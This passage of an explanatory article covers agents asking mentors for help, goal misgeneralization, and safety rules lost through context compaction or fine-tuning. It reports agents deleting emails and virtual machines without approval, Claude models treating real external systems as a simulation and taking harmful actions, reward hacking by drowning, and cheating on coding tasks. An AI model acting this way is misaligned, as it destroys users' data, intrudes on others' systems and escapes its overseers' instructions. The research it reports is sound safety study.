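When each input is one number, the agent makes 100 mistakes that each add a 1 in 10,000 risk of catastrophe, for a total risk of 1%. Most of its questions are the random ones in step 1, which it asks 10% of the time. When each input is ten numbers, the agent makes only about two mistakes, but covering ten dimensions with advice takes so many questions that it has to accept advice given for much more distant inputs, so each mistake can be very dangerous. It asks for help on 72% of steps and may still have a 50% chance of catastrophe.

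These figures omit constants that could make them better or worse, so they indicate scale and don't predict what a particular robot would do. The slow improvement is more reliable. With ten numbers per input, a million times as many steps would reduce the regret only from about 0.5 to 0.27, and the agent would still ask about half the time.

Even in the easiest case, a human mentor would have a lot of work to do. A robot that makes ten decisions a second takes a million steps in about 28 hours, so a mentor who had to answer 100,000 questions in that time would answer one every second on average. The theorem is more practical for an agent that makes a few important decisions a day, or whose mentor is another program.

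### Irreversible environments without resets

Theorem 5.2 compares the agent and the mentor on the same sequence of inputs, so it can miss mistakes when the agent's actions determine its later inputs. If the robot drives itself onto an icy ramp where even the mentor would crash, the crash adds nothing to its regret. The paper also doesn't cover ordinary reward. It leaves open whether an agent could earn nearly optimal reward in an irreversible environment, in one attempt without resets, while becoming self-sufficient.

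In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, Plaut and colleagues prove that an agent can do nearly as well as its mentor under these conditions. They compare the two by starting both in the same state and letting each continue from wherever its own actions lead. An agent that moves onto the icy ramp now loses all the reward the mentor would have earned by staying away.

The algorithm is essentially the same. The agent learns to predict the mentor and asks for help when the nearest relevant advice is too far away. Local generalization now requires that, in similar states, copying the mentor's action leads to similar probabilities for the next state.

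The proof splits the lost reward into two parts. The agent may choose worse actions than the mentor would in the same states, and it may reach worse states than the mentor would. The second part is harder to control because one bad step can lower the reward at every later step. But if each reward is between 0 and 1, a bad step can reduce the total reward over T steps by at most T. If the guarantee against catastrophe limits the combined risk of such steps to δ, the expected loss from them is at most about δ · T. That averages to at most about δ per step, which shrinks as T grows.

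Apart from constants and logarithms, both the lost reward and the number of questions grow like

T^((2n+1)/(2n+2))

Over a million steps with one number per input, the agent asks about 32,000 questions and loses up to 32,000 out of a possible million. With ten numbers per input, both figures rise to about 530,000.

Earlier guarantees of this kind, including Kosoy's for delegative reinforcement learning, required a finite number of states, so the agent could eventually ask about all of them. The 2025 result allows infinitely many states, which matters because a robot with a camera hardly ever sees exactly the same image twice.

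Plaut and colleagues say the algorithm isn't ready for practical use because it has to know the class of policies, observe the state completely and measure distances between states perfectly. They compare the last requirement to having a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs, which nobody has built. Their agent starts without any recorded examples, and they suggest that providing a set of them could greatly reduce the number of questions it asks.

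### The agent that asked after passing the coin

Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, tested whether existing agents ask for help at the right time. They trained a PPO agent on CoinRun levels where the coin was always at the far right. In test levels, where the coin could be anywhere, the agent ran past it to the right-hand wall. This is an example of *goal misgeneralization*, in which an agent competently pursues a goal that matched the intended one only in training.

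The mentor was a second PPO agent, trained on the test levels. The first agent did no further learning, but asked the mentor for an action whenever a measure of uncertainty crossed a threshold. Five of the measures tested were based on the agent's action probabilities. With one of these, for example, the agent asked for help when the probability of its most likely action was too low. Across 1,000 levels, help improved performance with every measure, even when the agent rarely asked.

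But the agent asked for help mostly at the right-hand wall, after it had missed the coin. It seldom asked as it approached the coin, which had been moved to the middle of the level after training. Missing a coin does no harm, and the agent could sometimes still go back for it. If there had been a hole in the floor instead of a coin, the agent would have asked too late.

Trinh and colleagues then tried Deep SVDD, a novelty detector that learns a compact region containing the training data and measures how far a new input lies from the region's centre. It did better with the agent's internal representation of the image than with the image itself, but even then it only roughly matched an agent that asked for help at random. Random asking also clearly beat all five measures based on action probabilities. It probably helped because it spread the requests over the whole level, so some came before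 the agent had passed the coin.

To find out what was missing, the researchers trained two more networks on the test levels to decide when to ask for help. The one given the game images asked 11.4% of the time when the coin was on screen and never when it wasn't. The one given only the agent's internal representation asked less often when the coin was visible (6.1%) than when it wasn't (13.4%). It had learned to ask near ledges instead, where the coin often was.

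The agent's internal representation probably didn't include the coin. In training, running to the right always earned the reward, so the agent never needed to notice the coin. This is a serious problem for any rule based on distance, because a dangerous situation can look close to a safe one, as with the world model that left out the block in the maze, and the agent then doesn't ask for help.

### Missed requests, slow mentors and bad advice

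A larger comparison suggests that CoinRun was not unusual. *Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) compared 23 methods for deciding when to hand over control in 19 environments, including grids, video games and simulated robot arms. No method was best in more than three environments. Asking for help at random, at a well-chosen frequency, again worked surprisingly well. Simple confidence scores significantly outperformed Deep SVDD in 10 environments.

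These scores measured reward minus a penalty for asking, which makes random asking look better than it would if mistakes were fatal. Suppose the delivery robot asks at random on 30% of its decisions and passes three staircases, with one chance to ask at each. It will ask at all three only 2.7% of the time.

Danesh and colleagues also found a way to set the threshold without access to the expert or the test environment. They trained a deliberately weak agent on a few of the training tasks and used the normal agent as its expert. Methods tuned this way ranked first in 14 of the 19 environments. Still, a network trained directly on the test tasks did substantially better in 10 environments, so the information needed for better decisions was often available. The researchers caution that their simulated experts may not reproduce the variability and biases of human experts.

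The theoretical results assume a mentor who answers at once. An agent that can safely do nothing, like the one Liaw and Plaut studied, can wait for a reply. Other agents have to ask earlier, when the danger is harder to recognise.

The guarantees also depend on how safe the mentor is, because an agent with zero regret is just as likely to cause a catastrophe as its mentor. Plaut and colleagues argue that it may be better to avoid high-stakes applications that lack an almost perfectly safe mentor. Their proofs also assume that the mentor follows a fixed policy, but a person may answer differently when tired.

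Agents built on language models also judge poorly when to ask for help. Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026), in *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, removed or obscured essential information in programming and database tasks and let agents question a simulated human. Four leading models of early 2026 solved 75–89% of the tasks within three attempts when given all the information, but 4–24% when they had to decide for themselves when to ask. Some rarely asked and guessed confidently instead, while others asked broad questions that didn't address what was missing. Reinforcement learning that rewarded relevant questions improved a smaller model's questions and its success rate, including on a type of task it hadn't trained on.

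## Do agents built on language models face the same problem?

A language-model agent is a text-generating neural network connected to tools. The network reads a task and writes an action, such as a command to delete a file. Software carries out the action and adds the result to the *context*, the text the network reads before its next action. Developers train the network to predict large amounts of writing, then refine its behaviour with examples and reinforcement learning.

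A language model's weights usually stay frozen while the agent works, so a delivery robot controlled by one wouldn't lose its tendency to avoid stairs by driving along corridors for a month. It could lose that tendency if its developers later trained the model on something else. It could also lose a warning given only in its instructions, such as "avoid the east corridor this week", if that warning dropped out of the context.

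These agents also start with a lot of prior knowledge. A DQN agent learns that lava is deadly by dying in it, whereas a language model has read about lava. This knowledge only helps if the model connects it to its current situation.

### Lava and water in text

*Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (Çağatan and Zhao, 2026) converted the AI Safety Gridworlds to text. The prompt showed the grid as characters, identified the agent as the letter A and listed four possible moves. It didn't mention the goal, the rewards or any danger. The table gives average scores before any training on these tasks. The best possible scores are about 40 in lava world, where the agent must go around the lava, and about 45 on the island, where it must stay out of the water.

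| Model | Lava world | Island |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | −34.9 | 43.7 |
| GPT-5-mini | −34.1 | 46.0 |
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct | −54.7 | 45.2 |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | −6.5 | 45.5 |
| Qwen2.5, four sizes | −52.0 to −60.3 | −2.1 to −7.6 |

In lava world, a successful crossing scored about 40 and a fatal one about −55, so the average scores imply that GPT-5-mini got across about one time in five and Qwen3-235B-Thinking about half the time.

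The models correctly identified the lava cells, so ignorance of lava doesn't explain these failures. In one failed episode, GPT-5-mini moved along below the lava, miscounted the columns, wrongly identified its position as under the safe gap, and stepped up into the lava.

The smaller Qwen2.5 models did about as badly as Qwen3-235B-Instruct. Two of the four sizes averaged exactly −52, which is the score for one ordinary step followed by a step into the lava. Wandering until the 50-step limit would have scored −50.

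Çağatan and Zhao then used reinforcement learning to train the Qwen2.5 models, which have 1.5, 3, 7 and 14 billion weights. Their algorithm, GRPO, has the model make several attempts from the same starting point and reinforces the actions in attempts that score above the group's average. All four models learned to succeed in lava world. Çağatan and Zhao don't state whether the validation maps differed from the training maps, so the models may have learned particular layouts rather than how to handle lava that has moved.

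On the island, the models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters learned to head for the water. Entering the water ends the episode, as reaching the goal does, and the models appeared not to distinguish the two. An agent loses 1 point per step, and the scores suggest that drowning carried no extra penalty, since the untrained 14-billion-parameter model averaged −2.1 with no variation between runs. Drowning on the second step would score about −2, while wandering until time ran out would score −50. Unless an attempt in the group reached the goal, GRPO would therefore reinforce drowning as quickly as possible. A variant of GRPO that gave credit to individual steps didn't help. The agent learned to reach the goal in only one run, which used the 14-billion-parameter model.

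The smaller models never learned to avoid the water, so this failure isn't forgetting. It resembles the one in the experiment by Sanchez and colleagues, where constant fear gave an agent a reason to end the episode by walking into the road. The larger models nearly solved the island without training, so broad knowledge can prevent such a mistake, but they did badly in lava world.

### Rules that drop out of the context

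A context has a maximum length. When it is nearly full, the software usually has a model summarise the work so far, then continues from the summary alone. This is called *compaction*. If the summary omits a rule that appeared nowhere else, the agent loses access to it.

In February 2026, Summer Yue, the director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, asked an agent called OpenClaw to suggest which emails to archive or delete, and to wait for her approval. It deleted more than 200, according to TechBriefly (2026). She couldn't stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer it was working on. In a post reported by Fortune (2026), Yue explained that the agent had behaved well for weeks on a test inbox but lost her original instruction on the real one. The real inbox was larger, and she blamed compaction, in which an agent summarizes earlier context to free up space. A test that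 never fills the context doesn't trigger compaction, so it can't reveal this problem.

In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model. In 100 sessions, the agent reviewed an inbox under the same kind of instruction. The software compacted the context when it exceeded 100,000 tokens (words or parts of words). The agent then received a scripted request to continue, which did not approve any deletions.

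No agent deleted anything before compaction, but 30 of the 100 did afterwards. Deletions occurred in 2 of the 25 sessions where the summary kept the rule and in 28 of the other 75. Restating the rule straight after compaction reduced the number of sessions with deletions from 30 to 13. Some deletions may have remained because a summary can also change the task. One summary turned the request for suggestions into an instruction to delete promotional emails and spam.

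*Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026) made a more direct comparison by giving seven models the same prohibited request with and without compaction. With the full history, no model broke the rule. After compaction, they broke it 30% of the time on average, with rates ranging from 0% to 59% across models. In a further test, one model broke the rule in 60% of cases when the summary omitted it and in none when Chen restored the rule to the summary. The same model also obeyed the rule in a long, uncompressed context, so context length alone didn't cause the violations.

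Compaction raised violations by 50 percentage points for company-specific rules, such as a spending limit of $100, but by only 6 points for general safety norms, such as not disclosing a customer's social security number. Because of their training, models tend to follow general norms even if nobody states them. A language model controlling the delivery robot would probably still avoid an open lift shaft after compaction, but it might enter a corridor that was closed this week.

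These rates depend on how much the software shortens the text. In Chen's tests, violations rose from 7% with 300-word summaries to 28% with 15-word ones. But models also lose rules during realistic work. Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, gave agents long programming tasks with three rules against cheating. On average, the first summary omitted about one of the three rules and the tenth about two, even though the software explicitly instructed the model to keep constraints. Each summary builds on the previous one, so a lost rule rarely comes back.

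The average number of rules omitted per summary varied widely by model, from 0.51 for Claude Opus 4.6 to 1.76 for GPT-5.4 and 2.73 for GPT-5.3-Codex. In 44 real coding sessions, summaries lost 36.8% of users' instructions about what not to do or touch, but only 6.2% of their feature requests. An agent can often recover a feature request from the files it has been working on, but those files may contain no sign of a prohibition.

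Agents sometimes break rules for reasons other than losing them. In the programming tasks, cheating began before the first compaction. Agents have also caused damage without any reported loss of instructions. eWeek's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol Accused of Deleting Files, Production Data* describes a coding agent that had permission to remove three named virtual machines. When it couldn't find them, it chose three others and deleted work on them without asking. Willison (2026) quotes OpenAI's explanation that, in a handful of other cases, GPT-5.6 mistakenly deleted the user's home directory while trying to set up a temporary directory.

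An agent can avoid losing rules by storing them outside the summary. Wang and colleagues wrote software that extracts the user's constraints and adds them to the context after each compaction. It preserved more than 90% of them, while the ordinary methods they tested preserved 17% on average. A similar method eliminated violations in Chen's main tests and added only about 47 tokens. Like ShieldPPO's table of past mistakes, the stored rules don't depend on a memory that keeps changing. But they don't block actions as a shield does, so a language model can still break a rule that is in its context.

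### Real systems mistaken for a simulation

*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) examines four incidents in which Claude models gained access to other organisations' real systems during security exercises. The models were told they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. Their assumptions fitted the intended exercise, not the environment they were acting in.

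The clearest example is Claude Mythos 5, which repeatedly described its surroundings as a simulation. Anthropic showed each piece of evidence from the incident on its own to separate copies of the model, which judged 79% of it to come from real systems. During the incident, the model's reasoning clearly recognised such evidence as real in only about 1% of its actions. So the model could interpret the evidence correctly but discounted it in context. This differs from the agent in CoinRun, whose internal representation probably didn't include the coin.

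The researchers then replayed parts of the incident with altered evidence. Stronger signs at one point that the systems were real raised the share of replays in which the model acknowledged that possibility from about 11% to 88%, but its actions hardly changed. It stopped continuing as before only when given an unambiguous statement that it was on the public internet, and it still looked for a simulated alternative in 22% of those replays.

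A reminder of which systems were part of the exercise stopped the model 90% of the time when it was the last thing in the context, but only 40% of the time when it came three turns earlier. The earlier reminder was still in the context, so keeping a rule there doesn't ensure that the model continues to obey it. The model's recent activity seemed to outweigh the instruction.

Compaction had mixed effects on this bias. When researchers paused the replay and asked about possible real-world harm, the model acknowledged it up to 88% of the time near the beginning, almost never after the first compaction, and about 30% of the time after the second. Losing context may have removed some of the model's earlier justifications as well as useful information.

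The other incidents involved different mistakes. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that it had permission. It stopped more often when told what it was allowed to do, but not when given more evidence that the company was real. A notice that access was prohibited reduced the share of replays in which it continued from about 69% to 23%, and an explicit note from the operator reduced it to zero.

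Training may have contributed to the models' mistaken belief that they were in a simulation. Many of Claude models' training environments are simulations, so assuming that they are in one is usually correct. Anthropic suggests that this may bias the models towards the same conclusion when they are uncertain, though it found no single root cause. The incidents are evidence that the models misjudged their surroundings, but they don't show that the models had forgotten an earlier lesson about real systems.

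Newer models did better in a simulated version of the security exercise, but not well enough to rely on. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of 150 runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. The two newer models took such actions only when they stated that the environment was simulated. They were right, so it is hard to estimate how they would behave in a real system.

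### Does further training wear away safe behaviour?

Developers often *fine-tune* a finished model by training it on examples of a particular task. This can make the model less likely to refuse harmful requests, even if the examples are harmless. Some recent papers treat this as catastrophic forgetting. One of them, *Unforgotten Safety* (2025), attributes the loss to changes in weights that are important for safe behaviour. *When Safety Becomes An Outlier* (2026) discusses another explanation, that safety training mainly shapes the first few words of an answer and leaves the rest of the model's behaviour largely unchanged.

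*Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) tests whether models retain safe behaviour learned through reinforcement learning. The researchers first trained Mistral and Qwen models on 1,000 harmful prompts and 1,000 harmless ones, with the harmless prompts included to discourage the models from refusing everything. They then fine-tuned the models on Alpaca, a set of ordinary instructions and answers, and tracked safety scores as the models' behaviour moved away from the original policy. FRPO, a method designed to make the results of the first stage last, preserved the safety score better than ordinary GRPO in both models. The two methods had produced equally safe models before fine-tuning, so a safety test at that stage wouldn't have shown which model would retain more of its safety.

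Developers can also mix safety examples into the new training data, which is a form of replay. But *Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting* (2025) found that adding too many of these examples made models refuse harmless requests. Similarly, replaying a rare accident too often can make a robot avoid a useful shortcut.

How much a model forgets probably depends on how developers train it. *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain* (2026) argues that supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates example answers, causes far less forgetting than people think. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) examines how training a model on its own current outputs, as reinforcement learning usually does, can reduce forgetting. But when an agent chooses where to go, the data it generates may contain no examples of a danger it has learned to avoid.

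Two of Anthropic's models became safer during reinforcement learning on one of the company's own measures. Its researchers scored models from 1 to 10 for how readily they argued their way past a rule or inconvenient evidence, with 10 the worst. Opus 5's average fell from about 4.4 early in reinforcement learning to 1.7 late in it. The choice of training tasks affected how much Mythos 5 improved. Two versions of it continued training from a shared checkpoint that averaged 5.2. The version trained with more tasks designed to teach appropriate boundaries improved to 2.8, while the released version improved to only 4.1.

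None of these experiments demonstrates the original cycle, in which an agent learns to avoid a danger, stops collecting data about it, forgets it and returns to it. In the fine-tuning studies, developers chose the new data, so any lack of harmful prompts wasn't caused by the model's caution. In the compaction studies, the weights never changed. The cycle could still occur in language-model agents that train by using tools, because an agent that learns not to delete files will produce fewer examples of what happens when it does.

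To test for this problem, researchers would have to keep training such an agent after it had learned to avoid a specific danger, and frequently measure how likely it was to return to that danger. Anthropic compared only early, middle and late stages of training. In the Pong experiment, the probability of a catastrophic action kept rising and falling, so three measurements could easily have missed the peaks.
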